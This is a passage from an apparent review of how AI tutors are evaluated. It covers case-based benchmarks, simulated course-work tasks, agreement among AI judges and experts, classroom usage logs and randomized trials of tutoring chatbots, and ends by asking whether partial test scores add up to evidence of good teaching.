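Its developers searched ERIC, the US Department of Education's education research database, and found 4,755 candidate papers. Language models reduced these to 300 detailed case studies describing 518 students or groups of students. For each one, a Gemini model extracted what the student did, what the teacher tried and how it turned out. It then wrote scenarios with short dialogues that end with the difficult behaviour, such as refusal, withdrawal or an outburst, and turned the interventions that had worked into a checklist of two or three criteria.

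The model being tested receives the dialogue and one sentence about the setting. It writes either what the tutor should do next or a plan for the coming weeks. An AI judge passes the response if it meets at least one criterion, because the criteria are alternative ways of helping the same student. In a separate test, the model chooses among four strategies, one that worked for this student and three from other cases.

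| Model | Next step, written | Next step, chosen from four | Long-term plan, written | Long-term plan, chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 63.2% | 43.3% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 62.7% | 40.6% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.5% | 61.6% | 35.2% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.6% | 52.4% | 37.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.0% | 51.9% | 19.0% | 51.4% |

*TutorCaseBench* concludes that models recognise a suitable strategy more easily than they produce one. The table supports this for long-term plans, where Claude's success rate is about 19 points lower when it has to write the plan rather than choose it, but not for the next step, where seven of the 11 models, including the strongest three, did slightly better at writing than at choosing. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a written response can succeed by matching any of several criteria,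 while only one of the four options counts as correct.

The developers examined 50 cases that all 11 models had failed, and sorted the failures into four patterns:

- Comfort that leaves the problem in place. A girl refuses to present because she thinks her work is wrong, and calls herself "stupid". Her teacher's approach was to check the work with her and confirm that it was accurate. The models told her that mistakes are fine.
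- Standard help that misses the difficulty. A boy with language difficulties reads "5 times more" as an addition and writes 10. What helped was simpler wording, such as "double" and "triple". The models explained multiplication.
- Too much help. A quiet student is nervous while co-teaching a science lesson. The teacher took a seat as one of the students and spoke up only about errors in the science. The models kept coaching him to breathe, speak louder or start with a suggested sentence.
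- Keeping a task that should change. A student refuses a reading assignment and becomes disruptive. The teacher replaced it with a crossword, colouring or writing in a journal. The models tried to calm the student and return to the reading.

The nervous co-teacher case is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that models tend not to stay silent. Weaker models also relied on stock phrases. Llama 4 Maverick used "take a deep breath" in about half of its next-step responses, while no four-word phrase appeared in more than 9% of the top three models' next-step responses.

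A failure here means that the response didn't match what worked in a published case, and some of these responses may still have been reasonable. A teacher might well object to replacing reading with colouring, for example, because the child still can't read. The models also had much less information than the teachers, who had often worked with the student for weeks. The AI judge received a fuller description of the situation than the model did, so it could mark a response down for missing something that the model was never given. Giving the models strategies from similar cases raised their success on the next step by an average of 9.9 points, but lowered it by 5.2 points on long-term plans.

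The benchmark has no scores from human teachers, so nobody knows whether the best overall result for written responses, 55.8%, is far below what a good teacher would get. Twelve university students checked the material against the original papers and judged 96.6% of it to be at least partly supported, but two checkers gave the same rating to the extracted teaching strategies only 43.4% of the time.

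### When experts disagree

Scoring a decision as right or wrong assumes that competent teachers would agree on it, but they may not even agree on why a student went wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), two researchers read 100 excerpts from real online maths tutoring and labelled the reason for each student's mistake. The options were uncertainty, confusion with another problem, the wrong operation, a conceptual gap, a slip in carrying out the right method, or too little information to tell. The two disagreed on 29 of the 100 excerpts, even though they had already labelled more than 500 practice cases together. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.588. Cohn and colleagues deliberately included many cases that are hard to tell apart, so agreement on ordinary excerpts would probably be higher.

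The researchers then gave the same excerpts to GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Each model agreed with the researchers' final labels about as well as the researchers had initially agreed with each other (0.524 to 0.597). The models agreed with one another much better (0.755 to 0.781), and all three tended to identify conceptual gaps where the researchers did not.

This weakens one argument for trusting AI judges. *TutorCaseBench* reports that Gemini, GPT and Claude agreed at about 0.75 when they judged the same responses. That is good evidence that its ranking of models doesn't depend on the judge, but weaker evidence that the judgments are right. Chen and colleagues also use several judges, which protects against one judge's quirks but not against a mistake they all make. However, the judges in both benchmarks check specific statements written in advance, which leaves less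 room for interpretation than diagnosing a student from a transcript.

People agree much more on some educational judgments than on others. Experts who scored answers for *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark of education tasks, had an average agreement of 0.856. Raters for *L2-Bench* (2026), which covers second-language teaching, reached only 0.362 on a different measure of agreement.

The decision about Leo and Tom is probably sound because their records differ so much, but another TeachArena task is more open to dispute. Avery and Blair each learn a six-step procedure with a tutor. Avery fails the two hardest steps with almost no help, and Blair succeeds on every step with nearly full help. A week later, Avery gets 5 of the 6 steps right and Blair gets 3. Chen and colleagues accept only one answer, which is to give Avery more help on the hard steps and Blair less help. They treat the scores from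 a week later as a distraction.

The prescription for Blair seems right, since Blair never practised alone. But Avery struggled with little help and then did well a week later, so some teachers would leave Avery's lessons as they are. Research on productive struggle would partly support them, and delayed tests are the kind of evidence Adak and colleagues rank highest. Six steps from one learner are too few to show whether those teachers are right. A model that argued for leaving Avery's lessons unchanged would lose credit, although it might be reasoning as well as one that gave the accepted answer.

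### Work in an artificial school system

The course-work part of TeachArena has 137 tasks in a simulated learning management system, modelled on the widely used Canvas and filled with invented students' grades, quiz attempts, submissions and messages. In each task, an instructor asks the model to, for example, grade a set of programs or build a final exam from last year's results. The model works as an agent that can look up and change information in the system.

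In one task, the instructor wants to reach students whose grade is below 50 or whose attendance is below 40%. Three students qualify. A fourth, with a grade of 50.4 and 72% attendance, does not. The agent has to write privately to each of the three using only that student's data, send the adviser a summary with full details, and post a message to the class without identifying anyone.

In another task, the agent has to choose topics for revision from the results of last year's 120 students and this year's six. Only 40.0% of last year's students and one of this year's six answered correctly on the law of total probability, so this is a lasting weakness. Last year's students did well on the definition of conditional probability (72.5%), so a lower result among six students may be chance and doesn't justify changing the course.

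Programs check what the agent changed, for instance whether the right students received messages and whether the grades are correct. In 123 tasks, they also check the order of the agent's actions, such as whether it looked up the evidence before it wrote to anyone. AI judges assess reasoning and wording in every task, and the quality of documents in 83. Document quality multiplies the rest of the score, so an agent can't make up for a missing change with a well-written file.

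### The economics slides

One task begins with a past midterm exam in an introductory economics course. The 120 students who took it had trouble reading supply and demand graphs, and the instructor wants to fix this in the existing slides for week 5. The agent has to:

1. find that midterm, and not a current quiz on other material;
2. work out from the 120 attempts how often students got each topic right, and identify the four weak topics;
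3. read the week 5 slides;
4. revise those slides, adding diagrams and the figures from the exam;
5. write a follow-up quiz with graphs on the same topics;
6. inform the course adviser and post an announcement that names no students.

The order matters because each step depends on the one before. An agent that starts from the wrong exam may produce excellent slides about topics the students already understand. If it posts the announcement before making the slides, it tells the class about material that doesn't exist yet.

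Chen and colleagues compared three models on this task in the earlier version of their benchmark. GPT-5.5 completed it. GLM-5.1 wrote plausible teaching material but left the week 5 slides unchanged, and its quiz gave general practice instead of targeting the weak topics. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote fluent explanations but left out some of the required figures or images. That is a smaller fault, and some instructors would happily add a missing graph themselves.

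### Scores for course work

The best of the 17 models scored 0.704 on the course-work tasks, and the average was about 0.55. The scores by type of work were:

| Type of work | Tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Long chains that combine several types of work | 6 | 0.321 |
| Making materials, including images | 8 | 0.472 |
| Messages and announcements | 20 | 0.519 |
| Feedback and grading | 17 | 0.526 |
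| Course content, curriculum and tests | 15 | 0.548 |
| Adaptive review and mixed work | 22 | 0.555 |
| Analysis of learning data | 12 | 0.566 |
| Documents, pages, reports and worksheets | 10 | 0.584 |
| Gradebooks and spreadsheets | 13 | 0.623 |
| Advice, prerequisites and adapting to students | 14 | 0.641 |

The long chains were the hardest type for 15 of the 17 models. Scores on them averaged 0.238 lower than on the other tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.170 to 0.302. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that length may not be the cause, because these tasks also combine more kinds of work. There are only six long chains.

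Like the simulated lessons, most of these tasks give partial credit. In the earlier version, 11 models averaged about 0.70 on 60 course-work tasks but met all the requirements in only 32.7% of their attempts. An agent that grades every program correctly but sends the feedback to the wrong student causes a problem for the teacher, even if it earns most of the points.

The tasks can also contain mistakes. Chen and colleagues write that an agent that contacts students with grades "at or below 50" would wrongly include the student with 50.4. But 50.4 is above 50, so the check would catch that error only if the agent had also rounded the grade.

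Chen and colleagues used invented records, so they knew the correct answer to every task and did not expose real students' data. These records are tidier than a real gradebook, where a zero may mean a wrong answer, an absence or a quiz that the teacher forgot to mark. In the task about at-risk students, the instructor states an exact rule, while many real teachers would have a rough idea of who is struggling and would want to talk it over before anyone wrote to a student. In the economics task, the judges can read the revised slides and the quiz, but no students use them.

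## Trials and usage logs with real learners

Some evidence comes from students who used a tutor in a real course. The tutor's logs record what students did after each message, and a randomized trial compares students who got a tutor with similar students who didn't.

### What students do with advice

In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) examined logs from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Students submit code, and a program runs tests on it. When a submission fails a test, a language model writes advice for the student, who can revise and resubmit without penalty.

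The course changed its tutor between years. In autumn 2024, the tutor used the problem, the student's code and earlier attempts, and the test results. In autumn 2025, it also picked out likely misconceptions from a list the instructors had written and addressed them in its advice. Both versions ran on GPT-4. Niousha and colleagues compared them on ten problems that appeared in both years, with 3,188 submissions for the older tutor and 7,047 for the newer one.

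They first scored the advice much as in a reply benchmark, with GPT-4.1 labeling each message on MRBench's eight criteria. Both tutors got the wanted label on at least about 88% of messages for every criterion. The two largest gaps between them were just under six points, with the newer tutor locating the mistake more often and giving away the answer less often.

GPT-4.1 then compared each student's code before and after a message and judged, for each sentence of the message, whether the advice had influenced the change and whether the student had made the change correctly. If a message has three sentences and the student follows one of them correctly, the uptake is 33% and the success rate is 100%.

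| Assignment | Uptake, 2024 tutor | Uptake, 2025 tutor | Success, 2024 tutor | Success, 2025 tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 82.5% | 26.3% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 71.7% | 80.9% | 32.6% | 51.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 82.4% | 49.0% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 73.8% | 86.3% | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 64.0% | 84.9% | 47.7% | 52.7% |

Uptake was 9 to 21 points higher with the newer tutor, but success rose clearly on only the first two assignments and fell on the fourth. Niousha and colleagues conclude that rubric scores no longer distinguish tutors well once all of them reach a high standard. That seems right, although the newer tutor also scored higher on most rubric criteria, so a course choosing by rubric would still have picked it.

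A weakness of the success rate is that it was higher when the tutors revealed the answer. With the older tutor, students correctly applied 67.8% of the advice they used when the tutor revealed the answer and 50.9% when it didn't. With the newer tutor, the figures were 79.4% and 53.0%. Niousha and colleagues think the students were copying. Training a tutor to raise this number would probably make it reveal answers more often, as happened when Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded only their simulated student's solve rate.

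The comparison between the tutors is also weaker than it looks in the table. The 2025 students were a different group and presumably had another year to get used to chatbots. GPT-4.1 labeled only whether the edit matched the advice, so a student who found the bug without reading the message would count as having followed it. Two people checked its labels on just 20 interactions.

Students could rate each message, and they rated about 38% of them. Niousha and colleagues tried to predict whether a student would call a message helpful from the rubric labels, from uptake and success, and from all of these together. Uptake and success were more consistently linked to the ratings than the rubric labels were. But the rubric labels and the two behavioural measures improved the predictions by almost the same amount, and the combined model fitted less than 1% better than one with no information about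 the message. Neither kind of score predicts well what students find helpful, and helpfulness ratings don't measure whether students learned.

### High marks in practice, lower marks alone

A student can do better work with an AI tutor but learn less from doing it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). The trial ran in about fifty regular classes at a large school in Turkey, over four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with a chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, others used a version instructed to give hints and hold back the answer, and a third group practised without AI.

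Students' practice grades were 48% higher with a plain chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with one that gave hints. After the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had used the plain one scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. The hint group scored about the same as the students without AI, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

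If the students without AI had averaged 30 marks out of 100 in practice, the increases would put the plain chatbot group at about 44 and the hint group at about 68. Practice marks would therefore put the hint group first, the plain chatbot group second and the group without AI last. On the later test, the plain chatbot group came last and the other two were level.

Students' practice marks can rise without them learning more, because the marks measure what the student and the chatbot produce together. If a child asks a chatbot for 52 − 17, she doesn't have to notice that 2 is smaller than 7 or decide what to do about it, and those are the two steps she needs to practise. Because the chatbot does this for her, her mark goes up but she gets no better at doing it herself.

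The hint group's result is harder to explain. Its students did far better on the practice problems but gained nothing on the test. The hints may also have spared students some of the thinking, though less of it. Bastani and colleagues say the safeguards largely removed the harm, a more modest result than the practice marks suggest.

In other experiments, students did better when they received help immediately, although MRBench's criterion on revealing the answer more or less assumes that tutors should always withhold answers. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students a textbook passage to study for an exam with prize money or similar rewards at stake. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than students who had to read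 on their own first. In a Stanford review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5. Students who immediately received the answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who got encouragement and hints first.

Walker and colleagues suggest that why students use AI may matter more, because those who use it to understand something seem to do better than those who use it to produce work. In one study they cite, college students who used AI mainly for explanations kept more of their gains than those who used it to draft essays. But the students chose how to use it, so other differences between them could explain the result.

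### What counts as strong evidence

Few researchers run experiments like these. Walker and colleagues searched a repository that held 1,686 papers on AI in education at the end of June 2026, and 52 of them met the standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. The latest round started with 868 new papers, of which 201 were randomized trials or similar comparisons, 97 went to human reviewers and 32 passed. A language model did the first screening and may have rejected some good studies. Only five of the 42 papers on tools for students reported studies in American schools, rather than in universities or other countries.

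Adak and colleagues coded 88 tutoring studies. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 reported any later result for the learner or the task.

Trials usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.15 would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile, and 0.30 to about the 62nd.

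Two of the best-known trials, both summarised in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), used short lessons. In one, Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave Harvard undergraduates two physics lessons in random order, one in a well-designed active-learning class and one with an AI tutor built for the course. Tests given straight after the lessons showed that students learned roughly twice as much from the AI lesson. This is a demanding comparison, because active-learning classes are usually good. But the trial covered only two lessons and used a purpose-built tutor, so it is weak evidence about what a general chatbot would do over a semester.

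*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a study of 165 students in five British secondary schools. When a student's answer to a maths question on the Eedi platform revealed a misconception, a text chat opened with a tutor whom the platform presented as human. In some sessions a person wrote the messages, and in others LearnLM drafted them and an expert tutor revised each draft as needed before sending it. Students in the LearnLM sessions did at least as well as the others. Because the expert could catch any bad message, the result applies only to LearnLM under supervision.

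### One chatbot, two orders of problems

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a five-month Python course for high school students in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot and practice problems at four levels of difficulty. Half of them got the problems in each module in a fixed order from easy to hard, while a program chose the difficulty of the next problem for the other half.

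The program estimates each student's starting level, the highest level they could reach in the module, and how fast they learn. It updates these estimates after each problem, using a language model's assessment of how many serious attempts the student made and how productive the chat was. A student who asks what `remove` does in Python counts as more engaged than one who asks for the answer. The program then simulates many sequences of problems, finds the one that ends with the highest predicted performance, and assigns the first problem in that sequence.

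Chung and colleagues decided against ordinary Bayesian knowledge tracing. Students rarely got a program right on the first try, often because of a typing error, so a model given only right and wrong first answers would have estimated that no student was learning.

The final exam was on paper, with no devices. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those with the fixed order, though both groups completed about the same number of problems. The difference was 0.22 for beginners but only 0.01 for students who already knew some Python, perhaps because the fixed order suited them well enough.

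A reply benchmark would give the two versions identical scores, since they share a chatbot and its instructions. They differ in the outer loop, the choice of what to work on next, which none of the reply benchmarks tests. Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to engagement, because students with the adaptive order spent more time and made more attempts. They acknowledge that engagement wasn't randomized, so something else about those students could explain part of the link between engagement and the gain.

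### A tutor that students ignore

Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, asks guiding questions and holds back answers, a design that would tend to score well on reply benchmarks. Oreopoulos and Low studied it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where students who are behind in maths attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued as usual, often with different practice software.

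The program raised maths scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, instead emphasizes the paper's estimate of 0.14 for students who took part for the whole of the second year. The effect of full participation is worth knowing because many students left the remedial sessions once they had caught up. But the estimate assumes that the program did nothing more for students after they left. If they kept some benefit, 0.14 is too high.

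It isn't clear that Khanmigo contributed much to either figure. Students in the program averaged about 11 hours of practice in the second year. Estimates from other Khan Academy classrooms, without the AI tutor, range from 0.0047 standard deviations per hour on average to 0.0086 where practice was most efficient. Eleven hours at those rates would give

11 × 0.0047 = 0.05 to 11 × 0.0086 = 0.09,

and the measured effect of 0.08 falls inside that range. The practice alone could explain the gain. Oreopoulos and Low can't rule out some help from the tutor, because every part of the program arrived together.

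They can describe how little students used it. In the second year, 96% of students sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median student wrote to it on a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were:

- bare answers to Khanmigo's questions (39.4%);
- clicks on suggested prompts (24.2%);
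- minimal replies, such as "idk" or a demand for the answer (12.6%);
- messages unrelated to the maths, such as a request for a joke (9.3%).

The large share of bare answers is hard to interpret, because a tutor that asks short questions will get short answers, and "48" may be all that a question required. The missing messages after mistakes are more worrying, because that is when a tutor could find out what the student misunderstood.

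In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat open automatically shortly after the page loaded, instead of when students clicked on it. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants to use it as a tutor, but that most students don't.

Low use has been a problem in other schools too. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of a different AI tutoring program in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, when schools expected two half-hour sessions. Greater use doesn't always raise achievement either. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study of a reading platform in American elementary schools, where encouragement from human tutors led children to use the platform more but didn't raise their achievement.

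Benchmarks leave this problem out because their students always take part. The simulated student in a TeachArena lesson replies to every message, even if her profile makes her reluctant, and a fixed dialogue already includes a student's message. A real child who is happy with 45 may go on to the next problem without writing to the tutor.

### What teachers do with the tutor

Students in Sierra Leone used their tutor far more. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 junior secondary maths classes. Google researchers and the organisation Fab AI randomly assigned half the classes to use Guided Learning, a Gemini study feature, in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks.

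Teachers planned these lessons themselves. They wrote the learning goals and opening prompts, paired students at a shared device, led a class discussion afterwards and summed up the main points. Sixty-nine percent of the students reached the requested 12 hours, and the average was about 15 hours. Ghahramani (2026) announced the results for Google DeepMind that June in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*.

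Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test that an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and administered. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google puts the gain from the eight weeks of lessons at 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. This conversion assumes that students in poorer countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in a year. At the rate of 0.20 to 0.30 that Chung and colleagues use for Taiwan, the same gain would be about 0.9 to 1.3 years. Standard deviations are safer for comparing trials because they don't depend on an assumed yearly rate.

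Some students also missed a test. The AEA RCT Registry, where the researchers preregistered their plan, lists 1,637 students at the final test and 1,423 with complete data.

The chat records look much better than Khanmigo's. Google classed 97.4% of messages as part of on-topic conversations, and judged that students mainly wanted direct answers in 5% of conversations. Gemini asked a guiding question in 76.4% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2.1%. Khanmigo also asks guiding questions and withholds answers, so the tutor's style alone is unlikely to explain the difference in use. In Sierra Leone, the teacher had planned the lesson around the tutor, and each student sat next to a partner.

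The trial can't separate Gemini's effect from that of the lesson around it, because the other classes had their usual lessons, without the pairs or the new lesson plan. Google's researchers acknowledge that the teachers' contribution was as essential as the technology. Students who started out stronger in maths gained more, the opposite of the pattern among beginners in Taipei.

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) centred their experiment on the teacher's role. They encouraged instructors in statistics, data analysis and similar subjects to design whatever AI support they thought would suit their class, and gave them technical help. Some built coaches that ask questions, and others built practice tutors or simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start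 at once and which would wait a term, and compared exam scores with those from earlier years of the same classes.

The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers weighted each student equally and by 0.26 when they weighted each class equally. The exams that counted allowed no AI, and most were supervised and on paper. Attendance, homework and other signs of engagement didn't change measurably. Course evaluations didn't either, even though students who said the AI had improved the course outnumbered those who said it had made it worse by 16 to 1.

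Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own classes. But their trial doesn't test that explanation, because it compares instructor-designed AI with no new AI. A test would need a third set of classes using one standard tutor. The instructors probably volunteered, so they may be keener and more careful than most.

Walker and colleagues describe another university study, Barcaui (2025), with the opposite result. AI helped Brazilian undergraduates finish a presentation more quickly but lowered their scores on a surprise test of the concepts. Those students used AI to produce a piece of work, whereas most of Li and colleagues' instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. That could explain the contrast, but so could differences in the courses, students or tests.

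### When the test comes

The comparison groups and the timing of the tests differ almost as much as the tutors do.

| Trial | Learners | Compared with | Test of learning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 high school students, Turkey | Practice without AI | Without AI, after the practice | 17% lower scores with the plain chatbot, no clear change with hints |
| Kestin and colleagues | Harvard undergraduates | Active-learning class | Straight after the lesson | About twice the gain |
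| Chung and colleagues | 770 high school students, Taipei | Same tutor, fixed order of problems | Paper exam after five months | +0.15 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Remedial students in 18 middle schools, Tennessee | Usual remedial lessons, often with software | School tests each term | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| Google | 1,763 junior secondary students, Sierra Leone | Usual lessons | Outside test after eight weeks of lessons | +0.26 SD |
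| Li and colleagues | 7,200 university students | Similar classes still waiting for AI | Exams without AI | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |

A positive number in the last column can therefore mean several things. Chung and colleagues measured what better sequencing adds to a chatbot that students already have, so their 0.15 doesn't measure the effect of the chatbot itself. That result could be more useful than a larger effect measured against ordinary lessons.

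All of these tests came during the teaching or soon after it ended. Walker and colleagues found a few studies with a later test, and in some of them the gains remained three days to a week afterwards. In a study of 58 American high school students, for example, those who used an interactive AI textbook still did better than those with an ordinary digital textbook after three to seven days. Walker and colleagues say the evidence doesn't yet show whether gains last longer than that.

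The measured effect of AI help can depend on how soon students are tested. In a smaller experiment in the same Tennessee district, Oreopoulos and colleagues gave some students AI help after mistakes. The help made the next answer more likely to be right, but its effect on a short test one week later was small and too imprecisely estimated to distinguish from zero. An evaluation that scored only the next answer, as some methods for training tutors do, would have counted the help as a success.

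### Do better scores go with more learning?

A benchmark would be much more useful to schools if students learned more from the tutors it ranked higher. Testing this requires several tutors, each with a benchmark score and a measure of what students learned from it. No published study appears to have done this with an established benchmark of tutor replies, such as MathTutorBench or TutorBench.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) came closest. It tested 2,383 people, mostly of college age, on questions like those in the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an entrance exam for graduate school. Each person took a 27-question test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated educational videos, and then took a second test with new questions. The researchers randomly assigned students among 13 AI tutors. The tutors never saw the second test.

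AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did, or about one and a half to two extra right answers. On average, the AI tutors were 0.6 points behind the human tutors, a difference small enough for Northcutt and colleagues to call the two equivalent. They couldn't establish equivalence for the verbal questions alone. Since nobody practised alone for the hour, the study can't separate the effect of an AI tutor from that of an hour of GRE practice.

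In a second study, 51 expert tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems that the AI tutors had written. The researchers ranked the AI tutors on both, and on how often their conversations contained six good teaching moves, such as asking for an explanation. Anthropic's models did well on all three rankings. Some models that ranked poorly still produced learning gains similar to those from human tutoring.

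Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed partly explains this. Reply times ranged from 1.9 seconds for GPT-5.4 mini to 31 seconds for GPT-5.5 Pro. In the maths sessions, faster replies were associated with more messages from students, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains. These are correlations, and they didn't hold for the verbal sessions. Still, waiting half a minute for each hint would frustrate most people, and the main reply benchmarks don't measure reply time.

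This is weak evidence against relying on rankings. The conversation ranking is crude because a tutor gets full credit for making a teaching move once in an hour, and longer chats have more chances to include one. The learning gains are also noisy, with about 160 sessions per AI tutor and a standard deviation of about 16 points between sessions. By a rough calculation, two tutors would have to differ by about 3.5 points before anyone could be reasonably sure that one was better. That is more than half the benefit of AI tutoring over the videos, so even a perfect ranking of 13 decent tutors might not have matched the measured gains very well.

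The same noise affects the study's most striking result. Gemma 4 31B, which cost about seven cents per session, passed a test of equivalence with human tutors who would charge around $75 an hour. The test allowed a difference of up to 4.1 points in either direction, about two-thirds of the benefit of AI tutoring, and Northcutt and colleagues ran it on each tutor without correcting for the number of tests. Gemma may well be as good as a human tutor at this, but it could also be somewhat worse and still have passed.

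### What trials cost

Detecting small differences between good tutors would take very large trials. With gains as variable as those in StudentBench, a study would need roughly 1,000 sessions per tutor to have a good chance of detecting a two-point difference, or about 13,000 sessions for 13 tutors. Adjusting for students' starting scores would reduce the number, but the study would still need far more sessions than most developers could organise for each new model.

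Trials in schools are even slower. Chung and colleagues ran a pilot in the summer of 2024, held the final exam in June 2025 and published in August 2026. Oreopoulos and Low needed two school years, and they had to drop two schools, one because staff had moved students between grades and the other because it couldn't staff its remedial program. Li and colleagues needed the cooperation of 19 universities and still had too few classes to tell which of the instructors' many designs had helped.

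Models change while studies are under way. The Berkeley course was using GPT-4 in late 2025, and the study of Khanmigo ended in the spring of 2026. Northcutt and colleagues decided against following their students for months, partly because the tutors would be out of date before the results came in. Google's researchers allowed the model to change during their trial in Sierra Leone. Gemini 3.0 Pro replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro for the last three weeks, as it would have in any classroom using the app, so the 0.26 result reflects both models.

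Some conclusions from trials of older models go out of date faster than others. A newer tutor will make fewer mistakes in algebra, so an estimate of how often a 2024 model misleads students is soon out of date. Students' reluctance to ask for help probably changes more slowly, and companies redesign their products in response to it. After the Tennessee trial ended, Khan Academy gave school districts a new version in which Khanmigo starts by itself throughout practice, because students hadn't been seeking it out. Nobody has yet published a trial of that version.

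## Whether the partial tests add up

Trials are too slow to repeat for every new model, so it would help schools and developers if good scores on the quicker tests could together show that a tutor teaches well. The table compares the tests with the teaching cycle, in which a tutor gathers evidence, infers the learner's state, chooses help, gives it, and checks that the learner can work alone.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers observe | Claim it can support | What stays unseen |
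|---|---|---|---|
| Subject exams | Final answers | The model knows the subject | The whole cycle |
| Exams about teaching | A choice from a list | The model recognises good teaching when someone describes it | Gathering evidence, giving help, checking |
| Scored tutor replies | One message | The model can write a sensible next message | The learner's response, and everything after it |
| Records of learners' answers | Real answers over months or years | A learner model can predict the next answer | Choosing and giving help |
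| Simulated lessons | A whole conversation with an artificial student | The tutor acts well with a student who behaves like this one | Whether a real learner would respond or improve in the same way |
| Teacher decisions | A decision and the reasons for it | The model can interpret evidence that someone has selected | Gathering evidence, giving help, checking |
| Course work | Changes in an artificial school system | The model can carry out an instructor's request | What students do with the result |
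| Usage logs | What real students do after each message | Students act on the help | Whether they can work alone |
| Trials with real learners | Test scores with and without the tutor | This tutor raised scores in this setting | Which step was responsible, and usually whether the gain lasts |

Each step of the cycle appears somewhere in the table. But the evidence for different steps comes from different tutors, learners and tasks, so it doesn't show that any one tutor can carry out the whole cycle with one learner.

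### TeachArena's coverage table

Chen and colleagues compare TeachArena with 15 other resources in their own coverage table. Its eight columns are subject content, single tutor replies, whole tutoring dialogues, teacher judgment, work in school software, actions that follow teaching principles, checks on process and results, and learning outcomes. A tick marks a main target and a triangle marks partial coverage. TeachArena has a tick in all eight columns, and no other resource has more than two ticks.

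TeachArena's tick for learning outcomes is generous. The only other resources with one, ASSISTments and EdNet, have records from real learners. In TeachArena, a language model plays every learner, and another model takes the transfer check, which doesn't count toward the score. Chen and colleagues probably gave TeachArena the tick because 98 of the 100 tutoring tasks score changes in the simulated learner during the lesson. Most schools would not call those changes learning outcomes. In their limitations section, Chen and colleagues call for future work to connect TeachArena scores with long-term learning.

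The eight ticks also don't mean that one tutor did eight things for one learner, because TeachArena's three parts use separate tasks. A diagnosis that a model makes in a judgment task never becomes the starting point of a tutoring lesson. The work within each part is more connected. In the economics task, for instance, the agent has to use its own analysis of the midterm to revise the slides.

### Five steps at 90%

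Suppose a tutor gets each of five steps right in 90% of its lessons. With the girl who wrote 52 − 17 = 45, it would have to ask a useful question, work out her rule, choose the sticks of ten, use them without giving away the answer, and then set 304 − 126 for her to solve without help. The lesson succeeds only if the tutor gets all five steps right.

In 100 lessons, each step fails 10 times. How many lessons succeed depends on whether the failures fall in the same lessons:

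- If all five steps fail in the same 10 lessons, perhaps because those students hardly write anything, 90 lessons succeed.
- If the failures are independent, the share that succeeds is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or 59 lessons.
- If no two failures ever fall in the same lesson, 5 × 10 = 50 lessons fail and 50 succeed.

Five separate scores of 90% fit all three cases, so a developer can find out which one applies only by testing the steps together in the same lessons. The range of possible results widens quickly as the scores fall. With five steps at 80%, the share of successful lessons could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, and it would be 33% if the failures were independent.

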